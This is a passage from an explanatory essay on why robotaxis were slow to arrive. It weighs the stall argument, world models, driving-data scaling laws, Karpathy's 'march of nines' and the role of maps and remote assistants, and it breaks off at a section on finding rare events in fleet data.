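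The usual reply to LeCun is that a teenager's practice begins long before the first driving lesson. By 16, a person has spent more than 80,000 waking hours watching things fall and roll and guessing what other people are about to do. Half an hour a day as a passenger adds up to nearly 3,000 hours of watching traffic. By 2020, Waymo's cars had driven 20 million miles on real roads, which takes about 800,000 hours at 25 miles an hour. If all waking life counts as training, that is only about ten times the teenager's total. Evolution may also have contributed some knowledge. Chollet includes such inborn knowledge in the denominator of his formula, and his list of it begins with the ideas that the world contains solid objects and that other beings pursue goals, both of which are useful to a driver at a junction.

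LeCun accepts the premise and has estimated how much data a young child takes in. His calculation, reflected in the title of The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, assumes 16,000 waking hours by the age of four and about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves. That gives about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. But he replies that this early learning is exactly what machines lack. A fair comparison would have to start both learners with the same understanding of the world, and nobody knows how to give a machine that understanding. In Seoul, he contrasted AI that proves theorems with robots that struggle with chores a 10-year-old can do untrained, as Jo (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*.

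He proposes to supply it with a world model, a network that takes the state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. A car with a good world model could predict the results of several manoeuvres around the FedEx truck and choose the best one, even if it had never encountered such a truck. The hard part is choosing what to predict. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) explains that training a network to predict the next frames of a video pixel by pixel works badly because most of the detail, such as the movement of each leaf, is unpredictable. LeCun's alternative first converts the images into a compact description that leaves out such detail, then predicts how the description will change.

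*AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) reports a trial of this idea on driving. The network had not been trained to drive. Its goal was what the car's sensors actually recorded a few seconds later, and it had to choose from a set of possible paths the one it predicted would lead there. The goals were about 20 metres away on average, and it ended up 4.0 metres off when it had 256 paths to choose from and 2.8 metres off when it had 8,192. On a standard benchmark, it scored 67.3 out of 100 with 256 paths and 72.9 with 8,192. Without the penalty for unsafe driving, the scores were 84.1 and 86.5, so it was better at heading the right way than at getting there safely. The test also gave the network information that a real car would not have, because the goal came from future sensor recordings.

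A second result is more directly relevant to the prior knowledge reply. When a network that learned by copying human drivers started from the pretrained component, its score rose from 80.2 to 85.4. The gain is real but modest, and it was measured on a benchmark rather than in street driving. *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift* (Herau, 2026) describes a similar attempt by the company Applied Intuition to give software "road intuition" from millions of unlabelled dashcam clips before it learns to drive.

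Vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of images and text, already supply another part. Their training data includes many descriptions of parades, mattresses and roadworkers with signs, and they can usually identify these and describe what a driver should do about them. Marcus's parade from 2016 is no longer a good example of something a neural network can't handle. Developers have begun to use this knowledge in driving systems. The Conversation describes Nvidia's Alpamayo as an attempt to reason through rare cases instead of writing a rule for each.

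These models are weaker in the same area where Cummings said driving software was weak. USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don't Know What They Don't Know* reports that researchers at a 2025 workshop identified overconfidence as a big problem for AI in vehicles and other safety-critical machines. A car that misidentifies a strange object with high confidence will not slow down, as it could if its confidence were low. Describing a scene correctly is also not enough to predict, within a fraction of a second, where a rolling object will go.

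Pretraining therefore weakens the third step of the stall argument. Driving data alone may well be unable to teach a network to reason about unfamiliar situations, but a developer can get some of that ability from other sources, as the teenager does, and nothing in the argument limits how much.

### What the sceptics have conceded

LeCun has conceded little about driving, partly because robotaxis do not contradict what he now says. No company claims to have a level 5 car, and no car has learned to drive in 20 hours. But his claims are now so safe that they imply nothing about whether a robotaxi service will work in the next city. Chollet's best-known change of view concerns language models. In December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on a puzzle test he had designed to resist memorisation, he wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not.

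Marcus acknowledged in 2023 that snow and rain were less of a problem than in 2016. His doubts about Waymo later shifted to how far its approach would generalise beyond a few well-mapped cities with mostly good weather. He remains sceptical about AI in general, and in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) he disputes Musk's forecast that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

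Cummings has gone back and forth on self-driving cars. In December 2024 she told the podcast The Deep View that companies were never going to solve the problem of cars misperceiving the world. In the abstract for a talk nine months later, *What Autonomous Vehicle Failures Can Tell Us About Engineering Safety-Critical AI* (Cummings, 2025), she says that the dream of self-driving cars has "seemingly become reality" in a handful of cities. In a September 2026 interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she again denies that any car truly drives itself, because remote operators are "babysitting" all of them. Her example is the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when Waymo's cars blocked the streets while waiting for remote staff.

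Waymo would agree with the sceptics that safe driving at scale takes more than better AI. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says so in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has an obvious interest in making this claim because it has a long head start.

Brooks is the easiest to hold to account, because on 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. He was much more cautious than the car industry and was mostly right to be. At the start of 2024, after regulators had ordered Cruise's robotaxis off San Francisco's streets, he warned that another AI winter might be near (*Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, Los Angeles Times, 2024), but it did not come. He had also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off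 points before 2032. In January 2025 he noted that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", but he declined to count it because humans were helping the cars and the cars often would not stop exactly where he wanted.

Outsiders can now check how often humans help driverless cars. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed it happened every few miles, but Hubbard's figures for California in the third quarter of that year work out at about once every 200 miles. Although the companies' definitions of help may leave some of it out, the gap is wide enough to suggest that Brooks's figure was much too pessimistic by then. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, Brooks agrees to count services with remote helpers towards another forecast, that 50 of the 100 biggest US cities will not have driverless taxis before 2028. He does not apply this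 looser test to the 2032 forecast. If he did, that forecast would already look wrong, apart from his complaint about where the cars stop. He expected Waymo to finish 2026 with ten cities and did not see how it could multiply that by five in a year. Waymo's own map showed 15 by the end of October, so it would have to slightly more than triple its cities during 2027 to prove the 50-city forecast wrong.

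## The view that enough data and computing eventually work

Many people who build self-driving software accept that a network improves less with each extra million miles of driving data, but they think it keeps improving. They expect the gains to shrink in a regular way that engineers can measure and forecast, and data and computing to keep getting cheaper, so they believe a company that persists will eventually build a car that is reliable enough.

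### From chess to driving

The best-known statement of the general idea is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. Sutton (2019) argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had far outperformed methods built on human knowledge. His explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, so a program that can use more of it improves without waiting for people to add new ideas or expertise. Many chess researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The lesson is bitter because building in knowledge usually helps at first, and researchers enjoy doing it.

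The essay is easy to apply to self-driving cars, though it is not about them. A map drawn in advance and a rule for school buses are both human knowledge. If the pattern holds, systems that depend on such knowledge should lead at first, and a large network that learns from raw driving data should later overtake them.

Because the rules of chess can be programmed exactly, a chess program can play itself millions of times at the cost of electricity. Nobody has an exact simulator of cyclists and delivery drivers, so a driving network has to learn from recordings, or from a simulator that developers built with the help of recordings. Recordings don't get cheaper as fast as computing does. Even in chess, the winning machine judged positions with thousands of features, many of which its designers had tuned by hand. The lesson also has no timeline, so it is compatible with hand-built systems leading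 for a decade or more.

### Tesla, Wayve and Waymo

Elon Musk's version of this view relies on the size of Tesla's fleet. Tesla's customers buy the cars, supervise the driving and supply the recordings. In January 2026, after Nvidia announced its own driving software and Tesla fans replied that the software lacked real-world training, Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity", according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026).

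Tesla passed 10 billion supervised miles in May, with owners adding about 29 million a day, but it still had no version that they could use unsupervised, Carscoops reported. In September it put a few driverless Cybercabs into paid service in Austin, at a launch closed to the press and public, according to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*. This doesn't refute Musk, who had called the miles necessary but not sufficient, but it makes the figure useless as a forecast. His earlier figure was 6 billion, Electrek notes, and in a 2016 plan for the company he gave that as his estimate of how many miles regulators worldwide would require as proof, not how many the system would need to learn from. Waymo opened a driverless service after about 20 million road miles, so the 10 billion can apply only to Tesla's approach, if it applies at all.

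Alex Kendall puts more weight on the variety of training data than on its volume. In 2017, when most developers were still writing large parts of their systems by hand, he founded Wayve, a London company that sells driving software to carmakers. Wayve trains one end-to-end model on data from many countries, vehicles and sets of sensors. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall argues that no training set will contain everything a car meets, so the network must learn to generalise. As evidence, he says that Wayve gave journalists rides in a Nissan in Tokyo four months after first driving in the city.

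Wayve has also published more systematic evidence. After training mainly in Britain, its model needed only 500 hours of American driving to approach its British performance, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that adding American data to British data also lowered the model's error in Germany, where it had not trained. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes taking one model to 90 cities in 90 days without retraining it or using detailed maps. Wayve had no earlier data from about 13 of those cities (14%). By February 2026, it had driven in more than 500 cities.

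These results fit the view well, because a system that had only memorised London could not drive through Yokohama. But a human supervisor sat in the car throughout, and the number of cities does not measure how often the supervisor had to intervene. Wayve's London service with Uber, which opened in September 2026, also has a human in the driver's seat. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the law requires one because the cars hold ordinary private hire licences, although Britain had opened a route to driverless permits in May.

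Kendall told his interviewers that reaching level 5 driving simply by scaling up Wayve's current approach was neither economically nor technically feasible. He was sure it would work "at the limit", because with unlimited data the network would amount to a lookup table of past experience. He wants to raise sample efficiency instead, by picking out unusual recordings and by training world models that recombine real experience into new scenes.

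Waymo's researchers also find that "once you have a good architecture, performance scales with model size and data", as Vincent Vanhoucke put it on a slide in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company replaced many small networks with a few large ones, partly to benefit from the scaling laws that had driven progress in language models. But Waymo kept its lidar, its maps and a separate safety check that can veto a planned path. Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met Waymo's safety bar at the scale at which the company operates.

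All these versions make some predictions that the stall argument does not. Error should fall so smoothly with more data that engineers can forecast a bigger model's performance before training it. Each new city should need less local driving than the last. Failures should also become rarer even in situations that nobody collected data on or programmed for.

### How a power law works

The forecasts rest on a simple formula, the power law:

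error = a × (amount of data)^(−b)

The constant a sets the overall level of error, and the exponent b determines how fast error falls as data increases. Every tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same fraction, 10^(−b). On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the points lie on a straight line, which a forecaster extends to predict the error with more data.

If error halves with each tenfold increase in data, cutting it to a tenth takes 3.32 halvings, and so 10^3.32, or about 2,100, times as much data. Cutting it to a hundredth takes 4.4 million times as much. A car that crashed a hundred times as often as American drivers would need that much more data to match them. If its developer had already collected 300 million miles, it would need 1.3 quadrillion, roughly what all American drivers cover in 400 years.

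The answer depends heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent b | Error left after ten times the data | Data needed for a tenth of the error | Data needed for a hundredth |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 32% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.301 | 50% | 2,100 times | 4.4 million times |
| 0.188 | 65% | 210,000 times | 43 billion times |

A large fleet could plausibly collect enough data to handle rare situations if the exponent is near 1, but with the exponents in the table's lower rows, collecting more of the same kind of data would not be enough.

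Researchers often add a constant to the formula for the minimum that the error approaches but never falls below. Some of this unavoidable error is harmless. No network can reliably predict whether the driver ahead will turn left or right before the driver has decided, but a safe car can leave room for both possibilities.

### What Waymo measured

The largest published study comes from Waymo. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving, or 5.6 million miles, all by Waymo's human safety drivers. The networks received the positions of road users, lane lines and the state of traffic lights, which the sensing software had already extracted, rather than camera images. They used the past five seconds of this data to predict how up to eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds. The team trained 84 networks with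 between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on computing budgets that varied by a factor of more than 100.

A developer with a fixed amount of computing can train a larger network on fewer examples or a smaller one on more. Baniodeh and colleagues compared networks trained with the same amount of computing and found that the best size grew as computing to the power 0.63 and the best number of examples as computing to the power 0.44. With ten times the computing, a developer should therefore make the network about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computing, the best driving networks were around 50 times smaller than the best language models, so they needed many more examples for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that dull stretches of driving straight ahead are partly to blame, which would be a mild form of Liu and Feng's curse of rarity.

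Prediction error fell roughly as a power law as computing increased, but the results curved away from a pure power law, and adding a floor below which error would not fall fitted them much better. The team could not tell whether the floor reflected real unpredictability in traffic or limits of the study, such as overlapping examples and simplified inputs.

A network can predict recorded paths well and still drive badly, so the team also ran closed-loop tests, in which the system's own actions change what happens next. Each simulation lasted 30 seconds. Ten times a second, the network proposed 128 paths and the software followed one. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as computing increased, again towards a floor.

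This is the best evidence for the view, because it connects scale to driving rather than to prediction alone. But a single count combines collisions with timid driving, so it doesn't show the trend in collisions alone. Waymo wrote in a blog post about the study, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), that developers can begin to "know with certainty" that larger and better data and models will deliver better performance. The researchers were more cautious, warning that their computing budgets covered too narrow a range to establish a power law for any of the driving measures.

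They also tested whether a network can learn from watching other drivers. They trained some networks without the paths of Waymo's own car, then tested how well they predicted that car's path. Ten miles of watching other drivers were as useful as two to three miles of demonstration. Each car in a fleet records many other vehicles, so this could considerably increase the supply of data, though the study only used observations from Waymo's cars.

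### Studies outside Waymo

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study at Nvidia with a network that worked directly from camera images. They trained it on datasets ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving in more than ten countries, and tested it in regions absent from the training data. They measured the distance between the car's predicted position three seconds ahead and where the human driver took it.

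The exponent was about 0.4, which is fairly steep, but the fitted floor was only about 7% below the error they had reached with 8,192 hours. They estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000. These estimates may be too optimistic, because a curve fitted only to the smaller datasets predicted that about 4,800 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

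They then replaced the 18.4-million-parameter network with one of 31.5 million parameters, which matched the old result with about 3,000 hours. Much of the apparent limit on data had therefore come from the size of the network. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), another Nvidia paper, reports a plateau that also calls for caution. Going from 100,000 to 500,000 video clips cut the model's error by 13.4%, but going on to 2 million cut the remaining error by less than 1%. The team kept the number of training steps constant, so the model trained less on each clip as the dataset grew.

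Nvidia's closed-loop results were much less encouraging than Waymo's. On simulated motorways with little traffic, the average distance before the car left the road improved until the network had 256 hours of training data, then levelled off at about one kilometre. Neither a bigger planning component nor altered training images helped. Naumann and colleagues attribute part of this to a known weakness of learning by imitation. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings contain few examples of recovering from its edge. When the car drifts slightly, its position is unfamiliar to the network, which makes a worse prediction, and the car drifts further. Examples of recovery or practice in simulation would address this directly, while more recordings of good driving do little to fix it.

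Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), a team from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, found a similar split in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They used 4 million short demonstrations, about 30,000 hours in all. Error on recorded drives fell in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188, the exponent in the last row of the table above. They found no power law in closed-loop tests on 100 reconstructed scenes. Scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising with more data, but safety and comfort improved quickly at first and then slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Obedience to traffic rules fluctuated as the data increased.

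More recent work suggests that what a network is trained to predict from each recording matters, as well as the number of recordings. Imitation gives the network only a short path to copy from each scene. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes a model that also had to predict the next camera images, which gave it far more to learn from the same clip. On a dataset of 70 million frames, this brought gains that more path-copying data did not. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports more than 200 training runs with networks of up to 1.1 billion parameters, after which the researchers predicted the error of a 9-billion-parameter network to within 3.6% before training it. That network generates driving video and does not drive, so the result supports the claim that error falls predictably but does not show that cars get safer.

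### Average error and rare failures

All the exponents so far describe average error, and the main objection to the view is that the average can fall without failures becoming less common in the rarest cases. Suppose a network is off by 1 metre in 999 ordinary scenes and by 10 metres in one strange scene. Its average error is 1.009 metres. If more data halves the error in the ordinary scenes but doesn't change it in the strange one, the average falls by almost half, to 0.51 metres, but the car will still crash in the strange scene.

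Averages can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the car gets into trouble whenever its error exceeds 3 metres. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, that happens about 27 times in 10,000. Halving the standard deviation reduces it to about twice in a billion, which is more than a million times rarer. The table would then greatly overstate the data needed to reduce crashes. But if the errors have a heavy tail, in which an error twice as large is only four times rarer, the same halving makes trouble only four times rarer. How much data a safe car needs therefore depends on the shape of the tail as well as the exponent.

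Tests on unusual scenes suggest that a few very large errors often dominate the average. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) compares six published driving models on such scenes. AutoVLA had a median error of 7.9 but a mean of 22.1. The best model, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, had a median of 2.7 and a mean of 3.3, so its errors were smaller and less skewed. The paper concludes that models that reason in words generalise better. Two of the three reasoning models did, but the third, AutoVLA, had the largest mean error of all six models. On a separate score for the choice of manoeuvre, even Alpamayo averaged 4.7, in a range that the paper associates with ignoring the route instruction or driving at the wrong speed. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) reports that in Northern Europe and India the same model misread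 traffic lights and misjudged which road users to give priority to. That study was preliminary and gives examples but no failure rate.

Distance from the recorded path is also a poor measure in a strange scene, where several responses may be acceptable. *WOD-E2E* (2025) introduces Waymo's own test set of rare situations, which make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving, and scores models against paths that human raters have judged. Models that had trained on similar scenes scored higher. But the experiment did not measure how scores change with more ordinary driving data, which is the evidence needed to support the argument.

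The scaling studies provide only a little evidence about rare situations. Baniodeh and colleagues ran their closed-loop tests on scenarios chosen to be interesting and varied, but reported only a combined result for all of them. Naumann and colleagues reported results separately for three manoeuvres, of which lane changes were the rarest, at 3% of the data. The error for lane changes was about 75% larger than for lane keeping and fell more slowly as the data grew, although the larger network helped most with lane changes.

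Zheng and colleagues added examples of two situations that their model handled badly, both of which involved moving between a main road and a side road, while keeping the whole dataset at 2 million demonstrations. Going from 643 to 2,569 examples cut the error in the first situation by 23%, and going from 4,972 to 21,836 cut it in the second by 33%. If the second situation had followed the overall trend, a 33% cut would have taken about 15 million extra demonstrations of all kinds, instead of about 17,000 of that situation. *OpenLongTail* (2026) similarly concludes that artificially generated video helps most when it resembles the rare events the developer wants to cover.

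This helps anyone with a large fleet, but it shifts the argument from how much data a developer has to which data it selects. It also has a limit, because 643 examples in 2 million demonstrations is about one every 23 hours of driving, which is common for a long-tail event. If a developer wanted about 2,600 examples of something that happens once in a million miles, Tesla's owners would drive past that many in three months, while Waymo's fleet, at 50 million miles a quarter, would take 13 years. For something that happens once in 100 million miles, even Tesla would need 24 years, assuming it could spot every instance in its recordings.

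For events that rare, the network has to rely on what it learned from other situations, and Zheng and colleagues have some evidence that it can. They trained a model on 21 kinds of situation and left out two, steering around an obstacle on a fast road and queuing to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations, the model did clearly worse on the missing kinds than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap had mostly closed, and on the fast-road obstacles its error was lower than on the similar situations. The researchers think it had combined high-speed driving with steering around obstacles at low speed, both of which it had seen in training. Nothing in the stall argument would lead us to expect this. But the missing situations were new combinations of familiar manoeuvres, and interpreting a police officer's hand signals would require a different kind of transfer. The test also measured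 closeness to a human driver's path, not crashes.

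## Two other explanations: the safety bar and the engineering around the learner

More than a decade ago, software could, on a good day, drive much as people do. Around 2014, a friend on Google's self-driving project gave the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy a ride around Palo Alto, and the car drove perfectly. Karpathy thought a product was very close. He went on to lead Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that self-driving was still nowhere near done.

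### The march of nines

Karpathy's explanation is that driving has an unusually large gap between a demonstration and a product. A demonstration has to work once, on a route its makers chose, while a product must almost never fail on any trip, because a driving mistake can kill someone. He calls the years in between a "march of nines", where 90% reliability is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. In his experience "every single nine is the same amount of work", and he guesses that his team at Tesla got through two or three in five years.

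A car that handles 99.9% of miles without a serious mistake still makes about one every 1,000 miles, which adds up to 13 or 14 over the distance a typical American driver covers in a year.

| Miles handled without a serious mistake | Nines | Mistakes in 10,000 miles | Mistakes in 50 million miles (about three months of Waymo's driving) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 500,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10 | 50,000 |
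| 99.99% | 4 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 0.1 | 500 |
| 99.9999% | 6 | 0.01 | 50 |

Patel put the human standard at one mistake every 400,000 miles, "or every seven years". The mileage and the time don't match, because an ordinary American would take about thirty years to drive 400,000 miles. But the mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's rate of one reported crash every half a million miles. Both rates correspond to between five and six nines of reliability per mile, while matching the human death rate takes about eight.

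The table also shows that Karpathy could have learned little from his ride. A car with only two nines drives ten miles without a serious mistake 90% of the time, so one perfect trip isn't enough to distinguish it from a car with six nines. Karpathy has drawn the same lesson and now describes himself as "extremely unimpressed" by demonstrations.

### What each nine costs

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gives a different estimate. In March 2026 he told John Collison, host of the podcast *Cheeky Pint*, that by the usual engineering rule of thumb "every next nine takes 10x more". At that rate, six nines take 111,111 times as much work as the first, compared with six times as much if every nine takes the same amount of work.

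Waymo's own history fits neither rule if we measure work in years. The project began in 2009, when around a dozen Google engineers fitted a Prius with off-the-shelf sensors and a PC, according to the University of Michigan's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses “prescience and patience”* (2025). Their goals were to drive 100,000 autonomous miles and to complete ten 100-mile routes without intervention, and they met both in roughly 18 months, according to Buteau's *Lessons from Dmitri Dolgov*. A car with two nines would complete such a route about 37% of the time, so two nines and some retries would have been enough. At that pace of nine months per nine, Google would have reached six nines around 2013, but Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, with a far larger staff. If each nine had instead taken ten times as long as the one before, work on the third alone would have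 lasted until about 2024.

Karpathy and Dolgov may be counting different things. If failures fall in inverse proportion to the amount of data, which is the most favourable of the power laws described earlier, each nine needs ten times as many miles. But a growing fleet collects miles faster. Waymo took about 15 years to drive its first 100 million fully autonomous miles and about seven months to drive the next 100 million, according to Buteau's summary of a talk by Dolgov. If the fleet keeps growing at a similar pace, collecting ten times the data might take roughly the same amount of engineers' time for each nine, so both rules could be right.

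### Whether the bar explains the delay

According to the safety bar explanation, robotaxis arrived late mostly because they had to be so reliable. Software handled ordinary driving long before anyone let it drive alone, but a company can't sell driverless rides until mistakes that injure people are very rare. On this view, getting from ordinary competence to that level takes many years of work, even when the technology is basically sound. If so, the delay is no reason to expect progress to stop.

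Few people in the field would dispute the first premise. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, writes that driving was "98% handled thirty years ago". He probably means a 1995 trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, on which a Carnegie Mellon University minivan steered itself 98.2% of the way while researchers worked the pedals. He writes that it took until early 2026 to handle the last 2% for even a single cross-country drive.

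Driver assistance is some evidence for the second premise. When a human stays responsible, the software can be far less reliable, and carmakers were selling such systems years before robotaxis opened to the public. Dolgov told Collison that a developer can take a general vision-language model, retrain it to produce paths instead of text, and get a car that drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions. Waymo published a model of this kind, called EMMA. Dolgov thinks this approach might be enough for a driver-assistance product, but he says it is orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs.

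The safety bar is less clear than the table suggests. Koopman expects society to compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time, regardless of average crash rates. He is predicting what people will demand, not claiming that it is the best way to save lives. If he is right, a fleet could have more nines than human drivers and still fail, because its few remaining mistakes would include some that no attentive person would make, such as endangering children near a school bus.

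The third premise is the weak one. The missing nines are the same thing as the long tail, and saying that they take a lot of work doesn't explain why. American drivers aged 16 and 17 have a police-reported crash about every 70,000 miles, which is nearly five nines, and most of them got their licence after about 1,500 miles of practice. A machine that learned as efficiently as a teenager would have come most of the way to the bar in a few months. Up to that point the machine faces no higher bar than the teenager does, so something about the machine must have made it slow.

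Someone who attributes the delay to the safety bar can accept all of this and reply that inefficient learners reached the market quickly in fields where mistakes do little harm. Users can refresh a chatbot when it makes a mistake, but Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios that nobody can "hit refresh" on a car, and that even the best AI models still hallucinate. This reply seems right, but the safety bar is still only half of the explanation. The delay came from an inefficient learner facing a very high bar, and a better learner or a lower bar would have made it much shorter. People still disagree about whether more work will keep adding nines of reliability. Karpathy thinks it will, while the stall argument implies that at some point it will not.

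### The engineered-success argument

Karpathy also warned Patel that the empty driver's seat is "a little bit deceiving", because people in remote centres help the cars. He said the companies have, in a sense, only "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Several roboticists and safety engineers go further and argue that this remote support is the main reason robotaxis work at all.

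Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the fullest version of this explanation in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*. He starts from a shortage of data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest set of recordings of people guiding robots through tasks by remote control lasts about one year. Robots could close the gap by recording data while they do paid work, but nobody will pay for a robot that keeps failing.

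Goldberg proposes combining learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning separate modules that engineers can test and replace one at a time, and step-by-step algorithms based on geometry and physics. One of his examples is the Kalman filter, which dates from 1960. To track a cyclist, the filter predicts her next position from her last known position and speed, then corrects the prediction with the new sensor reading, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Engineers can write the filter in a few lines of algebra, without any training examples. A company that builds on such methods can start with a narrow job, have remote staff step in when the robot gets stuck, and use the data it collects to move on to a related skill. Goldberg's example of such a skill for Waymo is merging on highways.

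In August 2026, Waymo reported more than 200 million fully autonomous miles, which is over 900 years of driving at 25 miles an hour. A working fleet can clearly collect data on a scale that remote-control sessions have not. Goldberg gives less evidence on how much of Waymo's success is due to the engineering. He writes that he has "been told" that such a combination is behind it. His first-hand evidence comes from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines have sorted more than 100 million packages. He agrees with Sutton that purely learned systems will win eventually, and disagrees only about how soon.

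Others doubt that this support is temporary. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) says of edge cases that there are "too many to train on them all", so remote assistants have to fill in. He objects to companies calling a car autonomous while it is getting this help. When a car "phones a friend, it is not really in autonomous mode", he writes in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. Brooks counts three crews behind Waymo's cars. One answers passengers' calls. Another can instruct a car to turn left instead of right, or to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. The third consists of gig workers who shut doors that passengers have left open. Brooks accepts that people may be happy with the service, but he denies that it is what the industry promised.

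The argument is that a learned driver is not reliable enough by itself, and that robotaxis succeeded because engineers reduced the number of surprises by choosing and mapping the streets, and caught many of the remaining errors with extra sensors, fixed rules and human helpers. If so, a successful robotaxi service is evidence that the whole system works, but little evidence of how well its network has learned to drive. Waymo's rejection of purely end-to-end systems supports the claim that a learned driver is not reliable enough by itself.

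Waymo's history is also the main evidence against this argument. Dolgov told Collison that the company's fourth-generation system, which served the Phoenix suburbs, contained many small learned models. For the fifth generation, Waymo made a much bigger bet on AI as "the backbone" and took on the hardest parts of San Francisco. If Waymo's cars depended mainly on hand-built support, it is odd that the company's great expansion came when it relied more on learning. Waymo now recommends letting data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant.

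This is strong evidence against the view that the network hardly matters. But Waymo also changed the sensors and computers, and gathered training data from all over the United States, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the larger models. The fifth generation also kept the maps, the lidar and the remote staff. Learning may have widened the range of streets the cars could handle, while this other engineering kept them safe enough to carry passengers there. The two also overlap, because Waymo's separate safety check is partly a learned system.

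Another objection is that the cars rarely need human help. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A post on Human Progress, a website about improvements in living standards, concludes that the cars handle the vast majority of situations on their own. That is true, but "the vast majority" may mean only 99% or 99.9%. On Hubbard's figures for California, Waymo's cars received help about once every 200 miles, so they drove about 99.5% of miles without it. If one in a thousand of those sessions prevented a crash, the assistants would prevent one about every 200,000 miles, more than twice as often as human drivers have a reported crash. If only one in a million did, the assistants would matter for blocked streets but hardly at all for safety. We can't tell from the number of assistants per car which rate is closer to the truth. Assistants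 can also make mistakes. Koopman attributes one robotaxi's illegal pass of a stopped school bus in Austin, in January 2026, to its remote assistant.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, expects the rate of human intervention to become the key metric for self-driving cars. That rate would be a good test of his view, but a car that needs less help might have learned more or be driving on easier streets.

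### Where the four explanations disagree

All four explanations are compatible with the bare outline of events, in which robotaxis came late and then spread quickly within mapped areas. They lead to different expectations on five questions of fact:

1. Can developers manufacture rare events? The stall argument depends on roads always producing something that the training data lacks. It loses much of its force if simulated oddities teach a network nearly as well as real ones. People who trust in data also need this to be true, at least for events so rare that even Tesla's owners hardly ever drive past one.
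2. What did the work? If the cars improved mainly when the networks and datasets grew, Sutton's lesson applies to driving. If they would become unsafe without maps, lidar or remote staff, Koopman and Brooks are closer to the truth.
3. How far does the skill transfer? If the learner stalls on anything new, the tenth city should take about as much driving practice as the second, and if scale works it should take much less. If the props matter most, the cost of a new city should depend on how fast a company can map it and staff it. If the safety bar is the main obstacle, most of the time should go into checking a car that already drives well there.
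4. Do repairs hold? On Karpathy's account, a fixed fault should mostly stay fixed, and the total should keep falling. If the sceptics are right, similar faults should keep returning in slightly different scenes.
5. How safe is the result? The bar can explain the delay only if companies actually waited until they had cleared it. Driverless cars should therefore crash clearly less often than people do, and a record no better than the human one would mean that companies had launched with several years of the march still ahead of them.

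## How rare situations are found, labelled and simulated

A large fleet encounters many unusual situations, but nearly all of its video shows ordinary traffic, and there is too much to store or watch in full. Developers therefore start by searching for the few seconds worth keeping, and simulate only the events that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

### Searching a fleet for hidden stop signs

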